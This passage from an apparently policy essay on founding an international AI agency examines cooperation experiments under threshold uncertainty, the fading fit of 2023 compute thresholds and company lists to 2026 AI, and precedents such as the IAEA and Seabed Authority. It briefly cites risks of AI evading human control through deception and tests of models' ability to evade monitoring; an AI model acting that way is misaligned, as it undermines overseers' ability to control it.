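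In the theory, though, the tolerable range grows in proportion to the loss. If each player stood to lose about €95 instead of €15, cooperation could last even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. Governments might therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty about when AI would become dangerous if they all believed it could kill everyone, but many do not believe this.

### When the odds are unknown too

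In those games, the players knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) came closer to deep uncertainty in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* by hiding the odds as well. Groups of six played for ten rounds. Each player had €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 a round. If a group missed the threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money.

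Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew only that it was equally likely to be any of 13 values from €0 to €240. For the rest, another student had decided how many of 52 balls would carry each value, without knowing what the balls were for, and the players were not told her choice. Groups that knew the threshold gave an average of €121, and all ten reached €120. Groups that knew only the odds gave an average of €101, and two of the ten reached €120. Groups that knew neither gave an average of €83, and none of the ten reached €120.

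Uncertainty did less damage in this experiment than in Barrett and Dannenberg's games. When players knew the odds, groups gave almost exactly €100, the amount that would have maximised their average winnings. Guaranteeing safety would have cost them all the money they had. The further effect of hiding the odds is also less certain than the averages suggest, because the difference between known and unknown odds was not statistically significant once Dannenberg and colleagues allowed for how each group had started.

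When the odds were unknown, the amount a group gave in the first round predicted its later giving well (a correlation of 0.78), while its stated target predicted it poorly (0.24). The least generous group began with €6 and ended with €26, and the most generous began with €14 and ended with €118. Afterwards, 40% of players in these groups said they had given less than planned because others had given little. This suggests that early action that requires some sacrifice, such as paying inspectors or opening a data centre to them, may build more trust than a declaration. But groups that happened to include more cooperative people would also have started and finished well, so the early payments may not have caused the later ones.

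In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether better information partway through the game could restore cooperation. They used much the same game with 240 people in Australia. At first, players knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others learned that it was between $108 and $132.

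The vague warning had little effect. After the precise one, groups gave significantly more, and seven of the ten reached $120, compared with three of the ten that received no warning. With so few groups, that difference in success could be due to chance. Only two of the ten gave the $132 that would have made them safe, although it would have cost each player $22. These results give some support to the expectation that a warning event would unite governments, but the warning would have to be quite precise.

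### Two kinds of ignorance

The theory of the veil and the threshold experiments concern different unknowns, so they do not conflict even though uncertainty helps agreement in one and harms cooperation in the other. The countries in Kolstad's theory do not know which of them will gain more. The players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments knew they were all in the same position, so uncertainty could not hide who would gain more, but they did not know how much effort would be enough.

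Uncertainty can also affect whether people keep an agreement more than whether they make one. In Dannenberg and colleagues' games, the average goal that players first proposed was between €122 and €124 whether or not they knew the threshold, but they paid much less towards that goal when the threshold was uncertain.

Both kinds of ignorance exist in AI. A government that is unsure whether its companies will win the race has a reason to accept fair rules. If it is also unsure how capable a system must be to be dangerous, it has a reason to break those rules slightly, because a little more development will probably do no harm. A government tempted to cheat on MIRI's draft treaty would point out that developers had already trained dozens of models above the treaty's ceiling without a catastrophe.

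States can already estimate who is ahead in AI and by how much, but they have no comparable estimate of where the danger begins. They may well settle the first question before the second, and the leader would then lose its reason to accept fair rules before anyone could show it where to stop. This favours settling membership, voting rules and inspection rights early, and adjusting the limits as the evidence improves.

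### From students to governments

The students in Dannenberg and colleagues' games earned about €15 on average. They could see what each player had given, but they were anonymous, had no way to punish anyone, and would probably never meet again in the same group. Governments deal with each other for decades and can link an agreement on AI to trade or defence. The games may therefore make cooperation look harder than it is for governments.

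Experimenters also have to write down the rules. As *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* points out, laboratory games usually create uncertainty with dice or something similar, so participants know the possible outcomes and their odds. When the odds are hidden, some studies find worse results and others find no significant effect. Even the players in Dannenberg and colleagues' games who did not know the odds knew that there was a threshold, what range it lay in, and exactly what they would lose, none of which governments have agreed on for AI.

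AI also differs from the games in ways that make cooperation harder. In the games, a generous player can make up for a stingy one because all the chips go into the same pot. If a single developer can build a catastrophic AI system, restraint by all the others does not compensate. A player who holds back chips gains only a few euros, while a country that breaks an AI agreement may hope to gain power over its rivals. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the direction of an effect than about its size, and governments should not be expected to fail at the same range of uncertainty as the students in Magdeburg.

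Barrett and Dannenberg think a treaty needs its own penalties when fear of the threshold is too weak to deter countries. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries that did not join. MIRI's plan to deny AI chips to non-members would work similarly, as would a rule that only members may rent computing power in each other's data centres. Such penalties would give a country a reason to comply even if it doubted that the danger was near.

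## How far AI risks, capabilities and actors have shifted since 2023

In the worked example, the founders of an early agency were assumed to have an even chance of choosing the right target. Recent history provides a rough check on that assumption. Suppose governments had founded a strong agency in late 2023, soon after the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and built it around the ideas of the time. How well would its targets fit the AI of December 2026?

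The imaginary agency's founders could have borrowed almost everything from policies announced in 2023. In October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required American developers to report on any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. In July, the White House had obtained safety commitments from seven companies, all of them American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Bletchley Declaration, which both China and the United States signed, expressed concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation and the loss of human control. The agency would therefore have started with a compute threshold, a set of companies and a list of dangers, and its members could not easily have changed any of them.

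### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

Training compute is easy to work out. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token of text (a word or part of a word). The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the three figures gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold.

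In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this kind of rule. A developer can estimate the total computation before training starts, and a company that rents out chips can check it without learning the developer's secrets. Large training runs are expensive, so a threshold spares small firms. It is also hard to evade, because a developer who uses less computation will generally get a weaker model.

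Heim and Koessler accept that computation is only a rough guide to danger, so they would use a threshold as a first filter. A developer that crossed it would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would help determine which safeguards it needed. Biden's order mostly worked this way, requiring developers to notify the government, describe how they protected their models from theft, and share the results of tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave.

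*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that a fixed compute threshold would not stay useful for long. No government had explained why it chose its figure, and in July 2024 no model in use had reached the American threshold. Researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. Some small models also outperformed much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters.

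Developers have trained larger models since 2023, so more models cross any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would cross such thresholds if past trends continued.

| Threshold | Public models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
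| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

On these figures, the 2023 agency would have had almost nothing to inspect in its first year and a half and would then have needed to hire quickly.

Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach the same capability with less computation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had used less than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He said better algorithms had contributed most to recent growth in capabilities. He also said outsiders had typically overestimated the computation used to train Claude. This casts some doubt on Kumar and Manning's forecast, which extrapolates from such estimates.

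According to a rate cited in MIRI's draft treaty, the computation needed to train a model of a given strength falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in late 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in late 2026. An agency would have had to lower its threshold by a factor of 27 to keep catching models of that strength.

Kaplan's statement covered most but not all of the year's Claude models. In a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more. The agency might therefore have inspected the strongest models and missed others that were nearly as strong.

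Developers also improve models in ways that a count of pretraining operations leaves out. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the operations in this stage, partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation. Developers then relied more on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which they reward a model for completing tasks well.

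Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives some of Kaplan's figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better at pretraining than its o3 model but scored lower, 137 to 149. The EU's AI Act also counts later training, which looks wiser in hindsight. But counting it would not have fixed the American threshold because, according to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that its figures already include reinforcement learning.

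Training thresholds also miss the computation that models use when answering. Hooker warned of this two months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, dates a sharp acceleration to April 2024. The best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast after that date as before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined.

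These changes support Hooker's criticism of fixed thresholds. Heim and Koessler's defence holds only in part, because a dangerous model that the first filter misses may never undergo the later tests. Heim and Koessler did say that regulators should update thresholds and add other measures, but the imaginary agency could not easily do either. They also noted that it was unclear whether to raise or lower a threshold. Better methods are a reason to lower it, while evidence that the models above it are fairly safe, or a large number of small developers crossing it, is a reason to raise it.

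### What regulators might measure instead

Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that moves automatically, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. Hooker also wanted a threshold that adjusts to each year's models, combined with an index of several risk measures. An agency could plan its staffing around a rule like this, but the rule would release a model from oversight once developers had built much larger ones, even if the smaller model was just as dangerous as before.

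In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods, but neither measure accounts for reinforcement learning. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in relying on loss. According to Radar Digital, he warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers into more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Anthropic would instead combine tests of a finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building new systems.

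California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, kept the old computing threshold. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. The law requires a transparency report for a new frontier model, but not for a model below the threshold.

An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general use regulations to change which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power and instead asked the Department of Technology for yearly recommendations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The first are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, less than a month after Kaplan's disclosure. Legislators would then have to act on them.

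Lowering a compute threshold draws opposition. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 to a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵. He said it would burden smaller developers and was far below the roughly 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. Four days later, Kaplan disclosed that some frontier models had needed fewer than 10²⁶. Sacks may still be right about the cost to small firms, but his comparison overstates the gap between them and the frontier.

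### The companies and their chips

A list of companies would have gone out of date within months. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff, which effectively removed one of the seven companies on the White House list as a competitor. Kumar and Manning name xAI and the French company Mistral among the newcomers to the largest training runs, and neither had been on that list.

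China was the bigger omission. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a downloadable reasoning model based on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests. DeepSeek was not on the list, and V3 fell so far below the threshold that the 2023 agency would have missed it even if the company had been listed.

Other Chinese developers release their models openly too. By October 2026, the best open model on a measure of hacking ability in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. If an agency delayed an American model's release because it was too good at hacking, people might be able to download a comparable Chinese model about half a year later.

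A founding text that covered every developer in its member states would have stayed current longer than a list of developers. It would have included DeepSeek if China had joined. China might have done so, since it had signed the Bletchley Declaration, but accepting inspections would have been a much larger commitment.

Computing power has remained concentrated even as the leading companies have changed. Cihon and colleagues observed in 2020 that a few suppliers provided most of it, and the largest buyers are now expanding faster than the rest. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Patel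 (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects the two companies to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years. This forecast comes from a podcaster and his guest, but current spending is moving in that direction.

Even efficient training needs a lot of hardware. At the speed assumed in MIRI's draft, 10²⁶ operations would take about 13,000 H100 chips three months, and the chips alone would cost around $400 million. A company could hardly hide such a site from its suppliers or electric utility.

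But the number of chips needed for a dangerous model will probably keep falling. backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computation, and another commenter thought it meant secret projects would be easier and a pause would have to be shorter. Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities require. If the first Fable model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it.

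Biden's order also required companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s at full speed, a rule the agency could have copied. The site in the example above would be far too small to report. Monitoring chips was sensible, but the order's threshold was already too high to cover many of the projects that matter in 2026.

### The list of dangers

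Founders designing an agency in 2023 would have predicted the risks better than the capabilities or the actors. Biden's executive order that year gave three examples of what made a powerful model dangerous: helping novices make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. In 2026, Amodei included the same three dangers in his list for mandatory testing.

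There is now evidence for some AI risks. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident offers some evidence about loss of control. The evidence on biological weapons comes mainly from inconclusive tests.

The founders could have been right about a danger but wrong about how soon it would do widespread harm. Epoch AI reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. This is only mildly reassuring, because a poll of the public would miss most attacks on companies and governments, and criminals may need time to adopt new tools.

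The most important addition to the list of AI risks since 2023 is AI that automates AI research. The idea dates back to at least 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and cause an "intelligence explosion". But neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the examples in Biden's order mentioned it. By February 2026, Anthropic's risk report had a section on the subject, which the evaluation group METR examined in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

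Progress on research tasks helps explain the change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems had to reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later the test was too easy to be informative. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

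An agency focused on large training runs would struggle to detect this danger, because it depends on how a company uses the models it already has. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes more relevant measurements: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company allocates its computing power.

Outsiders depend on the companies for all of this. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic had given it extensive access. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Much of it also had several plausible interpretations. Inspectors with a treaty right of entry could have examined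 such material without the company's permission, even if it concerned a danger the agency's founders had not foreseen. They would still have found it hard to interpret, and states would probably have insisted on keeping much of it secret.

### The European Union's early law

When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, the draft classified AI mainly by use. It would have banned a few uses and placed strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and credit scoring, but it had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating the law. They added a chapter on general-purpose models before reaching agreement in December 2023.

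If the EU had finished the AI Act two years earlier, the law would probably have lacked the part most relevant to frontier AI. Sceptics of an early agency can fairly cite this as a reason to wait. But legislators could respond to ChatGPT quickly only because they already had a draft, experienced officials and a negotiation under way.

Under the new chapter, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. As Kumar and Manning point out, the EU's AI Office can raise or lower the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below it, and a developer can argue that a model above it should be exempt. The EU therefore has ways to correct its threshold that the imaginary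 agency lacks. Its threshold also started ten times lower than the agency's, although DeepSeek-V3 would still have fallen below it.

The duties for high-risk uses, the oldest part of the EU AI Act, have been the hardest to put into effect. They were due to begin in August 2026, with some following a year later. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026). The rules on hiring software will therefore apply more than six years after the Commission proposed them in 2021.

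This delay is weak evidence that the target was wrong. Employers still use AI to choose between applicants, and a major reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The delay does show that an institution can choose a reasonable target and still take years to act on it.

The same amendment added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, a harm the 2021 draft had not listed. The EU passed the amendment about eight months after the Commission proposed it. That is fast for an international body, but the EU has a parliament and can outvote individual governments.

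### Which targets lasted

| Target in late 2023 | Fit in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control | Good, but without automated AI research |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Poor: most Claude models released in 2026 fall below it |
| Seven American companies | Poor: no Chinese developers, and one company has left the race |
| Large groups of chips | Fairly good, but the reporting threshold is too high |

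The broad categories of risk have lasted best since 2023, followed by the physical chips, while exact numbers and company names have lasted worst. The categories lasted partly because they are so vague. "Loss of control" could cover almost any accident with an advanced system, so it would have been hard to prove wrong, but it would also have given an inspector little idea of what to look for. Founders who rely on broad categories still need someone to turn them into tests, and those tests will go out of date.

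The harm done by the outdated number would have depended on the agency's powers. If developers whose models crossed 10²⁶ operations had only had to register them and admit inspectors, the agency would have missed some important models but would now have three years of experience and contacts inside the leading companies. In the terms of the worked example, it would have been wrongly aimed but still worth something. If the agency had banned larger training runs, developers would have had an even stronger reason to get more out of smaller ones, and might have made the threshold useless sooner.

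## How earlier agencies fared when founded before their technology was understood

The agency of 2023 was imaginary, but governments have several times designed international bodies for things they barely understood. Four attempts from 1946 to 1982 help test whether a bad guess at the start ruins an agency. Two concerned nuclear energy, one the deep seabed and one Antarctica.

### The plan to own the world's uranium

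In March 1946, less than eight months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US State Department published a plan for the international control of atomic energy. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and a few other consultants had drafted it under two officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. They thought inspectors alone could not stop a state from turning a civilian programme into a military one. They therefore proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and run all the dangerous plants. States and companies could do the safer work under licence. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that none would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed.

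*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that nobody could make a bomb without uranium, and this belief behind the plan has held up well. The report acknowledged that control would be far harder if bombs could be made from clay or iron.

They also hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in another isotope, a form of the same element that ordinary chemistry cannot separate out. The fuel would still run a reactor but would not readily explode. The consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from reactors that used denatured fuel, and states and companies could run these reactors themselves. They thought a state that seized the fuel from one of them might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

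Twelve scientists, including Oppenheimer, qualified this in a statement that appeared twelve days later in the US Department of State's press release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They estimated that a state would need one to three years to build plants for removing the added isotope and process enough fuel for a significant number of bombs, but only months if it already had such plants. They therefore warned against counting on even one year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

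Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call denaturing a speculative technical fix that later experience has not supported, and think the planners could plausibly have known better. Their criticism fits plutonium better than uranium. Most power reactors today run on uranium too dilute for a bomb, but nobody found a reliable way to make plutonium unusable in bombs. Centrifuges have also made uranium enrichment plants much smaller and easier to hide than the huge wartime plants the consultants had in mind. An authority that followed the 1946 plan would have licensed some reactors because of a safeguard that did not work.

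The consultants expected to make mistakes. They wrote that the line between safe and dangerous work "will not stay fixed", and that an agency unable to keep re-examining it would not deserve confidence. This was an early argument for an adaptive mandate, but the consultants also wanted a very strong agency immediately.

The authority never opened. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the UN, first made its terms much tougher. Under his version, no state could veto the punishment of violators, and the Soviet Union would have to allow a survey of its resources before the United States gave up anything important. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states destroy all atomic bombs within three months and keep their vetoes. In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the Baruch Plan, but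 the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to end it.

Denaturing had little to do with the Baruch Plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan, because Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival.

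A different technical mistake may have done more damage. Many American officials thought that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and was many years from a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed that using the poor Soviet ore would take a "revolution in extraction techniques". The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but officials who expected a long monopoly saw less reason to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the first Soviet bomb test, in August 1949, surprised most American planners. Wrong forecasts can therefore weaken the case for waiting too, since people decide how long to wait by guessing how much time they have.

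### The nuclear bank that became an inspectorate

President Eisenhower proposed what became the IAEA in December 1953, when people thought uranium was extremely scarce. He suggested something like a bank from which states could borrow nuclear material for peaceful use. The agency began work in 1957. David Fischer, who helped prepare its opening and later became a senior official there, wrote in an anniversary essay, *Looking back* (1987), that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind, and that when the agency opened, none was likely to be achieved soon.

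| Intended task | Situation in 1957 |
|---|---|
| Reduce American and Soviet stocks of bomb material by storing some of it | The disarmament plan clearly would not work |
| Share out scarce nuclear material to produce electricity | Material was plentiful, and competitive nuclear power was still far off |
| Check that states used the material peacefully | The agency had no inspection system and nothing to inspect |
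| Act as a clearing house for secret nuclear knowledge | A UN conference in 1955 had already revealed almost all the secrets |

The agency's Statute still contains clauses about hiring guards for the stores of bomb material it never received.

The IAEA's early years were difficult. Cold War rivals on its board argued about who should represent China and whether to admit East Germany. The French governor reportedly called the agency premature. Staff kept busy by promoting medical and industrial uses of radiation and helping developing countries, though Fischer points out that the Statute mentioned neither field. The United States ran its own checks on the nuclear material it exported, and the European Atomic Energy Community devised an inspection system before the IAEA did.

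American and Soviet views on inspection began to converge in 1963, and by 1971 the IAEA had launched two comprehensive systems of safeguards, which check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The second system served the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which states originally agreed to for 25 years. The treaty's negotiators could use the IAEA because its Statute already allowed it to apply safeguards at the request of states, even for material that had not come from the agency's own stores. By 1987 the agency had safeguards agreements with 96 states.

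Sceptics of an early AI agency can point to a founding plan that had failed almost completely by the time the organisation opened. Advocates can reply that when the two superpowers were ready to cooperate, the organisation already had a laboratory, a board and some inspection experience. But states could have set up a new inspectorate in the 1960s, and the European example suggests this need not have taken very long. The early start probably saved some years without being essential.

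Under the inspection system, states declared their nuclear material and inspectors checked the declarations, mainly by counting and measuring at agreed points in declared plants. This worked well against a state that might secretly remove fuel from a known reactor, but much less well against one that built a second, secret programme.

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited the reactors at its Tuwaitha research centre while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings nearby. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they uncovered a large bomb programme. It separated uranium isotopes partly with giant electromagnets, as the Americans had done at Oak Ridge during the Second World War. Western experts had thought this method too inefficient for anybody to revive. In 1946,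 scientists had correctly warned that separation plants could go undetected.

Part of the problem was habit, since safeguards agreements already allowed special inspections but the International Atomic Energy Agency had not used them to look for secret sites. In 1992 its board confirmed that it could do so. When the agency demanded access to two sites in North Korea the next year, the government refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

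The agency's board made the main fix in 1997, when it approved the model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol must report a much wider range of activities, including uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, often with a day's notice, and take samples that may reveal traces of secret work.

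But states can decline the Additional Protocol. Hiroshima for Peace's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, citing a 2020 report, states that for 45 countries without one, the agency could conclude only that the material they had declared remained in peaceful use. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. The Toynbee Prize Foundation's (2024) review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the IAEA notes that the agency cannot stop or punish violators itself. The agency can report them to the Security Council.

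The bank Eisenhower proposed also opened eventually, on a modest scale. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supplies fail.

### An authority for a mining boom that did not come

Parts of the Pacific floor are covered in potato-sized nodules that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In the 1960s and 1970s, many governments expected companies to start mining them soon. The CIA unintentionally reinforced that expectation in 1974, when it used seabed mining as the cover story for sending a ship to recover a sunken Soviet submarine.

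Developing countries feared that a few rich ones would take all the seabed's minerals, and countries with mines on land feared that seabed mining would lower prices. After nine years of talks, states adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982. It declared the international seabed the "common heritage of mankind" and put its minerals under an International Seabed Authority. The Authority was strong on paper, since nobody could lawfully mine there without its permission.

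The negotiators had written detailed rules for the industry they expected. The rules capped production to protect mines on land and required companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining business, which member states would help to finance. A later conference could change the system, and the changes would bind even states that had voted against them. The Reagan administration refused to sign the treaty, and several other industrial countries did not join.

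Metal prices fell in the 1980s, mining on land remained cheaper, and companies lost interest, so the boom did not come. By late 1993 enough states had ratified the convention for it to take effect a year later, but nearly all were developing countries. The Authority was about to open without most of the governments that had the money and technology for seabed mining.

States had already begun informal talks on fixing the convention. In July 1994, four months before it took effect, they adopted a second treaty, the *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, which overrode parts of the 1982 text without formally amending it. The agreement removed the production limits, the compulsory transfer of technology and the duty to finance the Enterprise, and gave the main consumers and investors more power to block decisions. It also required an "evolutionary approach", under which the Authority's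 organs would grow as needed.

Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States still has not. When members elected part of the Authority's council in July 2026, Italy agreed to give up its place if the United States ever became a member, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

The negotiators of the 1990s also misjudged which issues would matter. According to a United Nations account, they took environmental questions off their list because these no longer seemed controversial in deep seabed mining. By July 2026, 46 countries wanted such mining banned or paused until scientists knew more about the damage it might do. The Authority could still act, because it already had a duty to protect the marine environment. But the changes made in the 1990s dealt with the disputes of 1982, and the main dispute today is about environmental damage.

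Founding the Authority early has not prevented delays. It has issued rules for exploration since 2000 but is still negotiating the rules for mining itself. In July 2026, its council was working through the third version of a combined draft. Members disagree about how to price environmental damage when nobody knows how large it would be. Many companies with exploration contracts have spent much less than they planned and blame the missing rules. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that some members also want to postpone the Authority's second general review of the system until the mining rules are ready.

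The old dispute with the United States over seabed mining has become a practical problem for the International Seabed Authority. In 2025, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, asked the US government for permission to mine in international waters under a 1980 American law. Other states say this would break international law. A US decision was due by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The company's subsidiaries that hold contracts from the Authority have also gone to an international tribunal to challenge its inquiry into whether they are following its rules.

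*Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States auctioned its first seabed mining leases, which cover 31.5 million acres and drew a bid of $6 million. The leases allow only exploration and are in American waters off American Samoa, outside the Authority's area. No company anywhere has begun commercial mining, according to *US moves ahead with first deep-sea mining leases* (2026), a statement by Seas At Risk, a campaign group that opposes such mining.

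Of the four cases, the seabed best supports waiting. Negotiators misjudged the economics, wrote their mistake into binding terms, and drove away the United States, whose cooperation matters most today. The United States might have stayed out anyway, since its Senate often rejects treaties and it did not join even after the terms improved. The early start also had one benefit, which is that states are debating whether to permit seabed mining before anyone has done it commercially, and 172 of them belong to a body with a legal right to refuse.

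### Freezing the claims to Antarctica

By the 1950s, seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952, Argentines fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but reserved the right to make them later. Nobody knew what minerals lay under the ice or could have mined them at a profit.

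Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, less than two years after the United States proposed talks. They did not settle who owned which territory. Countries with claims could keep them, but nothing a country did while the treaty was in force would strengthen its claim, and nobody could make a new one. The signatories banned military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions. Each of them could send observers to any station at any time without permission.

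The negotiators of the Antarctic Treaty left out rules on mining because the subject might have prevented an agreement. When oil prices rose in the 1970s, governments became interested in what Antarctica might contain. They spent most of the 1980s negotiating a convention that would have allowed mining under strict controls, and adopted it in 1988. Australia and France then refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the parties agreed to ban mining altogether. Such a complete reversal was possible partly because there was no Antarctic mining industry to object. Separate agreements cover seals and fishing.

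The treaty has kept the peace in Antarctica for over sixty years, even while Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982. Distance and cold may partly explain this, since few governments would fight for a place they could not use. But the treaty also removed a real incentive to build bases and send soldiers to support a claim.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 offers only limited support for founding an AI agency early. It created no agency, and it had no permanent secretariat until 2004. Instead, its members met regularly and inspected one another. The founders also did not have to predict a technology. They knew they wanted to prevent a territorial conflict, and they knew every country likely to start one.

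The Antarctic claimants also gave up little by agreeing to a freeze, because none of them was earning money from the ice. A freeze on AI development would require sacrifices immediately, because the leading companies already have large revenues. The Antarctic model fits better where nobody has yet gained anything, as in the proposed bargain between the United States and China over who reaches superintelligence first.

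### What the mistakes did to each body

| Body | What the founders misjudged or left out | Effect | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority, proposed in 1946 | Denatured fuel would be safe | Almost none; rivalry between the superpowers killed the plan | None |
| IAEA, 1957 | States would hand over scarce material for it to distribute | Delayed its main work, then redirected it | Additional Protocol, 40 years later |
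| Seabed Authority, agreed in 1982 | Mining would soon be profitable | Delayed it and kept major states out | Second treaty, 12 years later |
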